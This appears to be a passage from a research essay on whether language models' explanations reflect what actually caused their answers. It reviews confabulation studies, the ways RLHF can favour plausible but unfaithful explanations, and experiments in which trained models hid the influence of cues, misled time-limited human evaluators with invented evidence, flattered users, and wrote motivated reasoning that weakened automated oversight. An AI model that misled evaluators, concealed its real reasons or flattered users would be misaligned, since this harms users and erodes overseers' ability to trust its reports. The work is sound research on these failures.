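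In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) tried to separate the effect of accepting a false answer as one's own from the effect of inventing a reason for it. In two experiments, with 140 and 232 people, participants marked how far they agreed with 12 political statements on a scale from 0 to 100 mm. The software secretly moved two of the answers to the other side of the scale, and the experimenter then went over four answers, including those two, with each participant. Some participants only had to confirm each answer, while others also had to explain it. Participants corrected about half of the altered answers.

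Among the altered answers that people accepted, combined results from both experiments show the following average shifts towards the false position:

| | A few minutes later | About a week later |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed only | about 20 mm | about 10 mm |
| Confirmed and explained | about 30 mm | about 20 mm |

After a week, 41% of these accepted answers in the first experiment and 47% in the second were still on the opposite side of the scale from the original. For answers that the software had not changed, the figures were 12% and 17%.

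The table probably overstates the effect of explaining. People who had to explain their answers corrected more of the altered ones, so the answers they accepted may have been those they cared least about, which would also be the easiest to shift. When Strandberg and colleagues included the corrected answers, explaining added only about 3 mm in each experiment, which could be chance. Among accepted answers, longer explanations were not associated with larger shifts. The evidence that the alteration itself changed attitudes is much stronger. Counting all altered answers, people were still about 5 mm closer to the false position after a week in the first experiment, and about 7 mm closer in the second, than they would have been without the alteration.

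How long such changes last seems to vary. Taya and colleagues found that swapping people's choices of faces changed their preferences at first, but not a week later. By contrast, *Is Choice-Induced Preference Change Long Lasting?* reports that hypothetical choices between holiday destinations still affected people's preferences two and a half to three years later.

These studies show that a false belief about one's past choice can steer later choices, but not that this is useful, since the swapped answer came from a trick rather than a sensible habit. They also don't establish why it happens. Participants in the political study defended their answers aloud to an experimenter, which Strandberg and colleagues acknowledge may have worked as a public commitment. Asking some people to explain their answers in complete privacy would help separate the theories here too.

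### Language models and their own earlier text

A language model's earlier answers are part of the input for its later ones, as long as they remain in the conversation. An explanation that had no effect on one answer can therefore affect the next, without further training.

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, measured how much a model's first answer influences its final one. They gave Google's Gemma 3 12B two-option questions about the latitude of cities, then asked for a final answer, sometimes after showing it advice that supposedly came from another model. In some runs the model's first answer stayed visible, and in others they replaced it with "xx". The model changed its answer 13.1% of the time when the first answer was visible and 32.5% when it was hidden. When the advice contradicted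 the first answer, the figures were 39.2% and 85.0%.

Gemma was not simply copying the answer it saw. In an easier task, picking the even number from a pair, the researchers replaced its correct first answer with the wrong one, and Gemma changed that answer 74.5% of the time. The bias also depended on who had supposedly given the first answer. It disappeared when the researchers attributed the answer to another model of similar size, with Gemma changing the answer 33.2% of the time when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden.

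Kumaran and colleagues attribute the bias to a drive for self-consistency. The experiment does not establish that the model wants to seem consistent, if that is what they mean. People usually stand by what they have said, and a model trained to continue human text could learn this pattern without wanting to seem consistent. When its first answer was hidden, opposing advice also changed the model's confidence about 2.6 times as much as it should have, which one would not expect from a simple wish to defend itself. Because the model gave only a letter as its answer, the experiment shows an attachment to earlier answers, not to invented reasons.

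A study of OpenAI's GPT-4o comes closer to testing whether reasons guide behaviour. The psychologists Mahzarin Banaji and Steven Lehr asked the model to write an essay of about 600 words for or against Vladimir Putin, then to evaluate him. According to Harvard's *Can AI be as irrational as we are?*, the model's evaluations shifted towards the position it had argued. The shift was larger when the model was told it could choose a side, although the researchers also said that one side would help them more. After choosing to write a favourable essay, the model rated Putin's leadership 1.5 points higher than after choosing to write an unfavourable one, and his impact on Russia two points higher. The researchers found the same pattern with Xi Jinping and Abdel Fattah El-Sisi.

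People in similar experiments also shift their opinions more when they feel they chose freely. Psychologists often attribute this to *cognitive dissonance*, the discomfort of acting against one's beliefs. Lehr accepts that favourable text in the model's input would make later favourable text more likely, but says this cannot explain why the appearance of choice mattered so much.

The instructions alone might explain why a language model reports a more favourable opinion of a politician after choosing to praise him than after being told to. People who choose to praise a politician usually approve of him, while people who have to may not. A model that had learned this from human writing would predict a more favourable opinion after a free choice, even if it felt no discomfort. The model may also have written more enthusiastic essays when the instructions offered a choice. Researchers could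 check this by giving it the same essay each time and changing only whether it is told that it chose its side. If the difference remained, the essay's wording could not be the cause, but the model could still have learned the pattern from people.

An experimenter can test whether a model's explanation affected its later answers by removing the explanation. Suppose a model recommends a laptop only because it came first on a list, but gives its long battery life as the reason. The user then asks for a phone, and the model picks the one with the best battery. The experimenter can delete the sentence about battery life from the conversation and ask for a phone again, many times. If the model now usually picks a different phone, the explanation helped determine the choice of phone, even though it played no part in the choice of laptop.

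## What training on human approval rewards in an explanation

Suppose the model that picked a laptop because it came first on a list is still in training. When a user asks about the choice, the model sometimes writes that the laptop came first and nothing else stood out, and sometimes that it has a long battery life. The explanation about the list is faithful, while the one about the battery is idle, even if the battery is good. A person rating the two responses can look up the battery life but cannot see why the model chose that laptop.

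The reward model that stands in for raters during approval training also receives only text. It gives two identically worded responses the same score, even if the explanation names the real cause in only one of them. Training can therefore favour faithful explanations only where faithfulness correlates with something visible in the text, such as a clearer argument or fewer factual mistakes.

The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses the term "faithfulness bias" for a reward model's tendency to score plausible explanations above faithful ones. Raters who cannot see the cause of an answer could prefer either kind of explanation, so the direction of this bias depends on what they like.

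### How far a preference can shift a model

A reward model is an imperfect guide to what people want, so developers usually penalise the language model for moving too far from where it started. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) writes the goal as maximising the average reward minus *β* times a penalty. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new model's probabilities differ from the old model's. It is zero when they match and positive otherwise.

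Some algebra turns this goal into a simpler one, which is to bring the new model as close as possible to a particular set of target probabilities. The best new model matches the target exactly, which gives:

new probability = starting probability × exp(*r*/*β*) / *Z*

Here *r* is the response's reward, and *Z* is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. A smaller *β* weakens the penalty and allows larger shifts.

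As an invented example, suppose the model initially gives the faithful explanation 60% of the time and the idle one 40%, and that *β* is 0.5. A one-point lead in reward then multiplies an explanation's weight by e², or about 7.39.

| Raters' preference | Weight of faithful explanation | Weight of idle explanation | Faithful share after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle by 1 point | 0.6 | 0.4 × 7.39 = 2.96 | 17% |
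| Neither | 0.6 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Faithful by 1 point | 0.6 × 7.39 = 4.43 | 0.4 | 92% |

Approval training therefore amplifies whatever preference raters have, which need not be for idle explanations. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a one-point lead for the idle explanation means that raters choose it about 73% of the time, but the trained model gives it 83% of the time. If *β* were 2, the faithful share would fall only to 48%. If *β* were 0.1, the faithful explanation would almost disappear. Real training only approximates this optimum. The starting model also matters, because an explanation that it never gives has a starting probability of zero, which no reward can raise.

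### What raters can check

Raters can often check whether a stated reason is true, but seldom whether it affected the model's answer. If a model recommends a laptop for its battery life and the battery is poor, a careful rater will mark the explanation down. If the battery is good, the rater would have to reorder the list of laptops and run the model again to discover that battery life played no part in the choice. Ratings therefore push a model to give true and relevant reasons, but those reasons may not have affected its answer.

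Expertise only partly helps people judge explanations. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) gives the example of a medical explanation full of technical terms, which may convince a layperson while a doctor notices that the reasoning is flawed. But if a model guessed a diagnosis from the patient's postcode and defended it with sound medicine, the doctor would probably approve of the explanation because the medicine is right.

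Occasional checks can still reverse the direction of training. Suppose raters choose the idle explanation 73% of the time when they cannot check it and 5% of the time when they can. The two preferences cancel out if raters can check about a third of the explanations. This assumes that the reward model cannot distinguish explanations raters can check from those they cannot. If it can, training may produce faithful explanations where checking is easy and idle ones elsewhere.

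### When the real cause looks bad

Faithful explanations are at a disadvantage when raters dislike the real cause. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, gave models multiple-choice questions with an added cue, such as a statement that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. They selected cases in which the cue changed a model's answer. For each question, they then found two responses from the same model that gave the same answer, one that admitted the cue's influence and one that omitted it.

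Chua and Evans had no access to the developers' reward models, so they used OpenAI's GPT-4o to score each response from 0 to 10 for how well it followed instructions. Excluding ties, GPT-4o gave the higher score to the response that hid the influence between 63% and 71% of the time, depending on which model had written it. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, those percentages imply reward leads of roughly 0.5 to 0.9 points. With *β* at 0.5, such leads would reduce a 60% share of faithful responses to between 34% and 20%. This is only an illustration, because the percentages pool many different questions and GPT-4o is not a human rater.

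GPT-4o's preference is understandable. A response that favours answer A and then defers to a professor shows poor reasoning. The scorer also had no information that the cue had changed the answer, so it could not distinguish a true admission from an invented one. Brevity may have mattered too, since choosing the shorter response would have favoured the one that hid the cue. Penalising the admission could teach a model to stop relying on the professor or just to stop mentioning the professor, and the score does not distinguish between the two.

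Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, tested what happens when a reward model guides a language model in this situation. They gave Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, algebra problems along with a "math book" containing the solutions, which they told it not to use. In another task, the model had to choose a male or female pronoun to complete a sentence about someone with a particular occupation, without relying on stereotypes. To find out whether the model had relied on the forbidden information, they removed it and ran the model again.

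Keeping the highest-reward response out of 16 for each algebra problem raised accuracy from 75.2% to 93.6%, while the share of responses that admitted using the solutions fell from 2.7% to 1.7%. This isn't clear evidence of concealment, because accuracy also rose without the solution, and the advantage of having it shrank from 18.8 points to 15.0. The pronoun task gives clearer evidence. The share of stereotyped answers rose from 56.7% to 72.4%, and the part that depended on seeing the occupation grew from 7.6 points to 20.9, but admissions rose only from 23.3% to 30.3%.

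Ferreira and colleagues also trained the model on the reward models' preferences using direct preference optimisation, a simpler method that aims at the same optimum as the formula above. They counted an explanation as unfaithful if the model gave the answer that the forbidden information suggested, did not admit using it, and gave a different answer when it was missing. Judging by the majority of 16 responses, the shares of unfaithful explanations were:

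| | Before training | Smaller reward model | Larger reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 27% | 34% | 34% |
| Pronouns | 14% | 10% | 25% |

In the pronoun task, one reward model made explanations less faithful and the other made them more faithful. The differences were smaller for the model's single most likely response. The experiment shows that training on preferences can favour concealment in tasks designed to penalise honesty, but most questions people ask a model have no forbidden answer.

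### Do people prefer idle explanations?

There appears to be no published experiment where human raters choose between a faithful and an idle explanation of the same answer and the researchers know which is which. Without such an experiment, nobody can say which row of the worked example is closest to ordinary training.

The closest evidence suggests that raters are indifferent to whether an explanation predicts the model's other answers. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people could use an explanation to predict a model's answers to related questions. For example, GPT-4 said that it would be hard to find a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people there don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect it to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it said the opposite. On yes-or-no questions, such predictions were right only about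 80% of the time.

Chen and colleagues also asked people how plausible the explanations were. Plausibility had almost no correlation with how well the explanations predicted the model's answers (0.01 or 0.02, depending on the method). Different people's plausibility ratings correlated with each other at about 0.38, so careless rating cannot fully explain this result. Chen and colleagues concluded that training on approval might not make explanations more predictive. This matches the middle row of the example, where the faithful share stays the same, and does not imply that training makes explanations worse. The models they tested are now old, and an explanation can fail to predict a model's answers because the model is inconsistent rather than because the explanation played no part in producing the answer.

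A much smaller test supports the same conclusion. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) describes training intended to make models' explanations more consistent with what had influenced their answers. Three graduate students rated the plausibility of explanations from before this training at 2.92 out of 3, and of those from after it at 2.88. But both scores were so close to the maximum that the scale left little room to detect a preference.

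### What unreliable ratings do

If people do not have firm preferences between responses, training may amplify something other than what they value. In Wu's experiment, 50 participants each compared 20 pairs of AI responses from a public dataset. Wu swapped four of each participant's choices before asking them to justify what they had chosen, and they missed 91% of the swaps. This might seem to show that their preferences were not firm.

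Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps. In 42 cases they defended the response they had rejected, citing details found only in it. One person had chosen an explanation of why people call Lucifer the morning star, and then praised the other response for saying that Lucifer was the brightest object in the sky after the moon and the sun. In 69 cases the justification fitted the response they had chosen, which suggests that they remembered something about it. The other 71 justifications were too vague to classify. People therefore failed to report 91% of the swaps, but clearly justified the rejected response in only about a fifth of all cases.

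Some developers use AI models instead of people as judges, so Wu also tested fifteen such models. After each model had compared two responses, Wu calmly told it that it had preferred the other one. Nine of the models almost always objected, while the other six accepted the false claim between 4% and 33% of the time. Many seem to have relied on rereading their earlier reasoning. When the earlier message contained only a choice without reasons, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Mild pressure had a much larger effect than a false claim. When Wu correctly stated a model's choice but said the other response was much better and suggested reconsidering, the typical model changed its choice 91% of the time.

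Wu then trained small reward models on data in which a known share of the preferences had been randomly reversed. Reversing about 16% of the labels halved the average score gap between preferred and rejected responses in one model, while another needed about 33%. Accuracy, the usual measure of quality, hardly changed at first. In the more sensitive model, it fell by 0.9 points when 10% of the labels were reversed and by 4.5 points when 30% were. Accuracy measures only which response scores higher, not by how much, so it can stay high while the gap shrinks.

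In the worked example, halving a one-point gap would raise the faithful share from 17% to 36% if raters favoured the idle explanation, and lower it from 92% to 80% if they favoured the faithful one. Random mistakes therefore weaken selection in both directions and do not favour idle explanations. But they may give more influence to features unrelated to quality. When half the labels were wrong, which leaves no information about what people prefer, Wu's reward model still tended to score longer responses higher.

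The experiment is also weaker evidence about real ratings than the 91% suggests. Wu swapped the responses after people had chosen, whereas a real rating platform would already have recorded their original choice. Missing the swap shows that people held their choices weakly, but it does not show that those choices were wrong. The sample was small, AI models classified most of the justifications, and Wu did not run a full cycle of approval training. The participants also did not judge models' explanations of their own behaviour.

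### Other sources of idle explanations

A model might give idle explanations even if no human had ever rated its answers. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that models write plausible explanations by default because they learn from trillions of words of human writing. As *Properties and Challenges of LLM-Generated Explanations* (2024) points out, the explanations people write are usually incomplete, and models also reproduce human misconceptions. A model trained on thousands of laptop reviews may cite battery life when it recommends a laptop, whether or not battery life affected the recommendation.

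Another possibility is that developers reward only the final answer, which leaves the explanation free to say anything. A model might also have no access to the process that produced its answer, so that it has to guess at the cause much as an outsider would. These sources predict different results before and after approval training:

| Source of idle explanations | Before approval training | After approval training |
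|---|---|---|
| Raters' preferences | Possibly rare | More common, especially where the real cause is unwelcome and hard to check |
| Imitation of human text | Already common, and similar to what people would write | Little change unless raters prefer one kind |
| Reward for the answer alone | More common once developers reward answers, if the answer does not depend on the written reasoning | No change due to raters |
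| No access to the model's own processing | Common, and no more accurate than an outsider's guess | Still no more accurate than an outsider's guess |

The sources can also work together. In the formula, imitation would determine the starting probabilities, which raters' preferences would then shift.

In general, rewarding only answers does not seem to make explanations irrelevant to how a model reaches its answer. DeepSeek-R1 was trained mostly by rewarding correct answers, and its explanations mentioned the professor's influence in 59% of the cases where that influence changed the answer, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which has the same base model but more conventional training. Chua and Evans suggest that R1 had learned to write down relevant considerations because this helped it reach correct answers. If so, the benefit of writing them down should shrink when a question is easy enough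 to answer without doing so, or when developers penalise long responses.

Imitation can also teach a model to admit what influenced its answers, depending on whose explanations it copies. DeepSeek trained a version of Meta's Llama 70B to imitate R1's written reasoning, without the reinforcement learning that R1 had received. This version admitted the professor's influence 48% of the time, while the ordinary version almost never did.

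Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, provide evidence that models have some access to how they reach their answers. They asked 18 models to judge questions such as whether a patient had heart disease, and to explain their answers. Other models then predicted each model's answer to a slightly different case, with and without its explanation. The explanations eliminated 11% to 37% of the prediction errors. A model's own explanation helped more than one from a different model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger.

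But the advantage was small. For OpenAI's GPT-5 family, the models' own explanations eliminated 35.9% of the errors and other models' explanations eliminated 31.5%. An outsider could therefore have provided most of the useful information in the explanations, as in Nisbett and Wilson's study, where people guessed what had influenced someone else's judgement of a job applicant. The remaining advantage need not come from introspection. A model that gives great weight to salary when it judges whether an employee will resign may also be more likely to mention salary, without having observed its own decision.

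Mayne and colleagues also tested whether models hide embarrassing causes, as one would expect if raters had rewarded them for it. In one case, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men rather than swerve into four women, and said it was following a principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. But this doesn't seem to be typical. When models predicted people's incomes, their explanations were more likely to mislead every predictor if the new case differed in education or occupation, but not if it differed in sex, race or age. The models seem to have had more trouble explaining complicated judgements than admitting to unwelcome ones.

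The most useful comparison would be between the same model before and after approval training. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) comes close by comparing models trained only to continue text with versions also trained to follow instructions. It uses activation patching, which copies part of a model's internal activity from one run into another to see what influences its output. On average, the instruction-trained versions gave more faithful explanations, which is evidence against the idea that later training generally makes explanations unfaithful. However, instruction training usually combines approval with imitation of good answers, and a model without it may explain itself badly because it does not understand the task.

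### How far the comparison with evolution goes

The formula for approval training closely resembles a simple model of natural selection, in which a type's share of the next generation is proportional to its current share times its fitness. Approval training uses exp(*r*/*β*) in place of fitness. Halving *β* has the same effect as doubling the number of generations. In both cases, selection also depends on an audience that seldom sees the real cause.

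But raters have less reason to be vigilant than the listeners in Mercier and Sperber's theory, because a paid rater usually loses nothing by approving an idle explanation. The reward model also typically stays fixed while the language model learns to score well on it, whereas human listeners can become more demanding. Developers can collect new ratings, but they have to notice the problem first.

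Raters also know less about a model's behavior than people know about each other's. Anna's colleagues can see whether she goes out before her next early shift. A rater normally sees only one conversation, and will not find out whether a model that praised a laptop's battery ignores battery life when it recommends a phone. The model is therefore under less pressure to act consistently with the reasons it gives.

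Von Hippel and Trivers's theory of self-deception fits even less well, because written text can't reveal a lie through fidgeting or blushing. Omar's false belief about his gearbox could also harm him, whereas approval training penalises a model for a false account of itself only if the falsehood shows in the response.

Language models learn from the writing of people who already justify themselves to one another. If selection by listeners made human explanations persuasive, a model could learn to explain persuasively by imitation alone. Persuasive explanations in a trained model are therefore weak evidence that approval training produced them. If developers keep a copy of the model from before approval training, researchers can investigate this directly by asking both versions the same questions, a comparison they can't make with our ancestors.

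## Evidence on whether approval training makes models more convincing than correct

When a rater has three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long article, the model can earn better ratings by answering correctly more often or by writing arguments whose flaws a hurried reader will miss. Wen, Zhong and colleagues ran the first systematic test of which one approval training encourages in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024).

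### A test with human evaluators

One of their tasks was reading comprehension. A model had to choose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and argue for its choice. The researchers knew the right answers because several people had worked through each question without a time limit. The other task was programming, where a program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem, 34 on average.

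Wen and colleagues used two small models, Meta's Llama 2 7B for reading and DeepSeek-Coder 7B for programming. They trained each to imitate good examples, then gave it a form of approval training. For reading, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of arguments about this kind of question and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots' responses. For programming, they had too few human ratings to train a reward model. They instead rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests. This rule's correlation with people's verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between different people's verdicts.

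Next, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students who knew the programming language had ten minutes to judge each program. They did not know whether an output came from before or after the training, and they earned more for correct verdicts.

| | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, specialised reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
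| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Correctness hardly improved on either task. Approving a wrong answer raises both approval and evaluator error, while approving a right answer raises approval and lowers error. In programming, approval and error each rose by about 14 points. If correctness stayed the same, almost all the extra approvals must have gone to faulty programs.

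Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting, made more errors after the models were trained. Carelessness does not explain this, since evaluators used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540). When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for correctness rather than approval, the models became more accurate, and their remaining wrong answers misled people far less often.

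The evaluators' comments suggest that before training, the reading model sometimes invented irrelevant evidence or switched from defending one answer to defending the other, and that after training, it kept to one answer and invented evidence that fitted it. One evaluator, shown made-up figures about open-access publishing, wrote that the "statistics indicate that the answer is correct". The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to follow, so evaluators relied more on their own three to five tests, and faulty programs often passed all of them. In one example, the trained model's program passed the evaluators' checks and the earlier model's did not, even though they passed 26.8% and 58.3% of the full set of tests respectively.

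### What the reward model could not see

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll set out to build on this experiment and found serious problems in its code. Their article, ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, describes two in the reading task:

- The reward models saw the question, the two answers and the argument, but never the passage. They could not tell a real quotation from an invented one.
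- The language model saw only the first part of each passage, because the code cut its input off after 482 tokens. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged that about 86–88% of the shortened passages lacked the information needed to answer the question.

A model that cannot find the answer can do little to raise its score except argue better, and a reward model without the passage cannot penalise it for making things up. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, their trained models gave a single letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The original study's starting model already chose B 88.5% of the time.

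They then gave the full passages to both the language model and the general reward model. This required a newer model, Llama 3.1, which can take in longer texts, and they also had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed around 50% in the original set-up. To isolate the effect of the passages, they kept the newer model but removed the passages. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the gain came from having the passages.

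Chandna and colleagues attribute the original pattern, in which the reward rose while accuracy slipped, entirely to the missing text. But when they removed the text again in this last run, the pattern did not return, so the older model or its prompting must have contributed. Their criterion is also narrower than the original, because it requires accuracy to fall. A model whose score rises while its accuracy stays near chance may still have become more convincing without becoming more correct, which is what Wen and colleagues measured.

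Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the study with human evaluators or rerun the specialised reward model or the programming task. A single run took eight powerful processors about three days. They found that the study's code cut off roughly a third of the programming problems and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense style that evaluators found hard to read. But they said they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect in programming. The programming result is therefore more reliable than the reading result, but it is limited as evidence about approval training because the reward was a two-test rule that used no human ratings.

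Wen and colleagues replied that developers often shorten inputs because many companies cannot afford to train on long texts. They said they had withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long source. Chandna and colleagues answered that the paper never mentioned this choice, and that judges in the earlier studies it drew on had other information to help them.

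The defence is reasonable for raters, since many of them can't check the answers. It is much less convincing for the model, because a developer who wants correct answers about a text would normally let the model read it. The criticism gives no reason to doubt that the evaluators were misled, but it changes the likely cause from approval training in general to approval training in which neither the model nor its judge had the facts. When both had the facts, training on the same kind of reward made the model more accurate.

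Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback gives a model an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in products trained on feedback from their users. But they question how much effect the incentive has when the feedback comes from paid annotators.

### Length and repetition

A judge that cannot check an argument has to go by its appearance. In *Reasoning or Rambling?* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025), language models tried to argue one another out of their answers. The persuading model succeeded 46.3% of the time when it sent only its argument and 65.8% when it added its written reasoning. But meaningless filler of the same length worked almost as well as the reasoning (62.3%), and repeating the conclusion worked better than either (70.9%).

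Content still mattered. Success fell to 32.4% when the researchers substituted a different model's reasoning about the same question, probably because that reasoning often conflicted with the conclusion. The targets were models, and people would presumably notice a page of filler, so the result is relevant to approval training mainly where models replace human judges. It is consistent with Wu's finding that a reward model trained on meaningless preferences still favoured longer responses.

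### Agreeing with the user

A model can also win approval by telling people what they already believe, without making an argument. Researchers call it *sycophancy* when a model agrees with or flatters a user it should have corrected or challenged. Whether the raters are paid annotators or ordinary users matters here, because a user who votes on a response is often judging an answer to their own question.

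Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, compared three public collections of human preferences. Crowdworkers produced Anthropic's HH-RLHF, ordinary users voted in Chatbot Arena, and annotators in five countries produced Community Alignment, which was designed to capture diverse values. An AI grader, which matched human labels about 92% of the time, scored how much each response agreed with the user's claims. The figures below show, in percentage points, how much more often people preferred the more agreeable response than the less agreeable one.

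| User's claim | Crowdworkers | Chatbot Arena users | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Overall the preference for agreement was weak, and some of it was justified, since a response should agree with a user who is right. Ordinary users and crowdworkers differed most over invalid moral claims, such as a user's mistaken view of who was to blame in a quarrel. Between low-stakes and high-stakes conversations, the preference for agreement rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points among Chatbot Arena users but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 among crowdworkers. These gaps may not be due to the raters alone, because the datasets also differ in their conversations and in the instructions people were given.

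Even a weak preference can have a large effect on a trained model. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows that under the formula for approval training, agreement with a user's false belief increases exactly when agreeing responses have a higher average *weight*, exp(*r*/*β*), than correcting ones. This can happen even if their average *reward* is lower. As an invented example, suppose a model agrees with a false belief half the time. Every correction scores 1. Nine in ten agreeing responses score 0, but one in ten is charming enough to score 5, so the average is 0.5. If *β* is 10, agreement falls only slightly, to 49%. If *β* is 1, it rises to 85%, because the few charming responses become much more common. A developer who compared only average scores would have expected the model to become less sycophantic.

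### The GPT-4o update

The best-known case of this kind in a commercial product began on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it four days later. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

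A fuller account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. The release process had no test for sycophancy at the time.

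This is good evidence that users' approval can favour a worse model. It also supports the distinction Chandna and colleagues draw, since the trouble came after OpenAI added users' thumbs-up ratings to training. It is weaker evidence about how much those ratings contributed, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, had changed several things at once, and did not report retraining the model without the ratings.

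### How much agreement people want

Two experiments suggest that people dislike being contradicted but do not want constant flattery. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: one instructed to put accuracy first, two instructed to be sycophantic to different degrees, and one with no special instructions. When a simulated user kept insisting on a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version ended up correct 81.9% of the time, the one with no special instructions 59.6%, and the more sycophantic of the two 8.7%.

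The researchers then had 200 people each discuss topics such as a four-day working week with one of the four assistants. On five-point scales, people rated the accuracy-first assistant 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust on average, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the ordinary one. But the sycophantic assistants did no better than the ordinary one. Naveed and Fain point out that their instructions changed the assistants' tone as well as how readily they agreed, so people may have objected to how the assistant disagreed. Participants also never saw the questions used to measure accuracy, so they were not knowingly choosing a less accurate assistant.

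Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, studied 1,500 people making decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Their chatbot offered 63% more arguments for whatever the person was already inclined to do than against it. When they made the chatbot more sycophantic, people found it less useful and less enjoyable. They also compared the chatbot with 102 other models and found no trend towards greater sycophancy over time.

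The ordinary chatbot's slanted advice also did less harm than most researchers expected. People who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together after consulting it than people who had decided without it. Their answers to questions with a right answer also became slightly more accurate, so a model can flatter its users and still give them useful information. Of the 249 experts Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82.3% had predicted that the chatbot would drive people further apart.

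### Sycophancy before approval training

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three small models for sycophancy at each stage of training, using intermediate versions that their developers had published. Three tests measured whether a model gave up correct answers under pressure, echoed users' opinions, and validated users who asked for personal advice.

Most of the sycophancy appeared before preference training. In the personal advice test, for example, the model SmolLM3's score rose from 41.2% to 76.6% by the end of instruction training, in which a model imitates example answers, then fell to 74.2% after preference training. Preference training raised sycophancy in four of the nine combinations of model and test, by an average of 4.2 points. The largest increase was in how often the model Tülu 3 echoed users' opinions, which rose from 84.8% to 92.0%.

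We would expect this pattern if models mostly pick up sycophancy by imitation. However, Yang and colleagues note that larger commercial models, which had themselves been through approval training, wrote many of the example answers. The small models may have picked up the effects of that training from those answers. The models studied also had only 3 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and training may work differently for the largest commercial models.

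### Defending a trained habit

*The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (Howe and Carroll, 2025) examines the reasoning a model writes before it answers, whereas sycophancy and misleading arguments concern what a model tells other people. The paper also examines what happens when a model's instructions conflict with what training has rewarded.

Researchers trained a small model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, in five settings. In one, they rewarded it for complying with harmful requests. In the other four, it recommended one of two options, and they rewarded it for preferring safe options to risky ones, risky to safe, small immediate payoffs to larger delayed ones, or delayed to immediate. Afterwards they gave the model a list of principles that called for the opposite behaviour and asked it to reason through them.

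As training progressed, the models followed the principles less and wrote more strained justifications for ignoring them. One model, told to seek the greatest long-term benefit, recommended the immediate payoff over a larger, later one, writing "I may not even need it in a year". This looks like motivated reasoning and resembles Dana's excuse for keeping the cashier's money. Howe and Carroll also found that such justifications could make automated oversight less reliable.

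Another model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, scored the reasoning from 1 (genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). To check these scores, one researcher rated 50 examples from the setting in which the model had learned to prefer immediate payoffs. The two sets of scores matched exactly on 27 examples and differed by at most one point on 46. When the researchers reduced the scale to two categories, Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1, was 0.80.

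The agreement is close, but it comes from one setting and one human rater. The scores also closely followed how often the models disobeyed, so both raters may have judged the reasoning partly by its conclusion. The main prompt also asked the model what it thought the right answer was before it considered the principles, which encourages it to defend its first answer. Without that step, strained reasoning usually still increased, though less smoothly.

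The training in this experiment rewarded behaviour and penalised bad formatting. It was not meant to reward convincing justifications, so the strained reasoning cannot have spread because raters liked it. That reasoning appeared when the model's instructions conflicted with a trained habit. The model must have learned to write plausible excuses elsewhere, either from human writing or from Meta's own training, which had already included human preferences.

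### From answers to self-explanations

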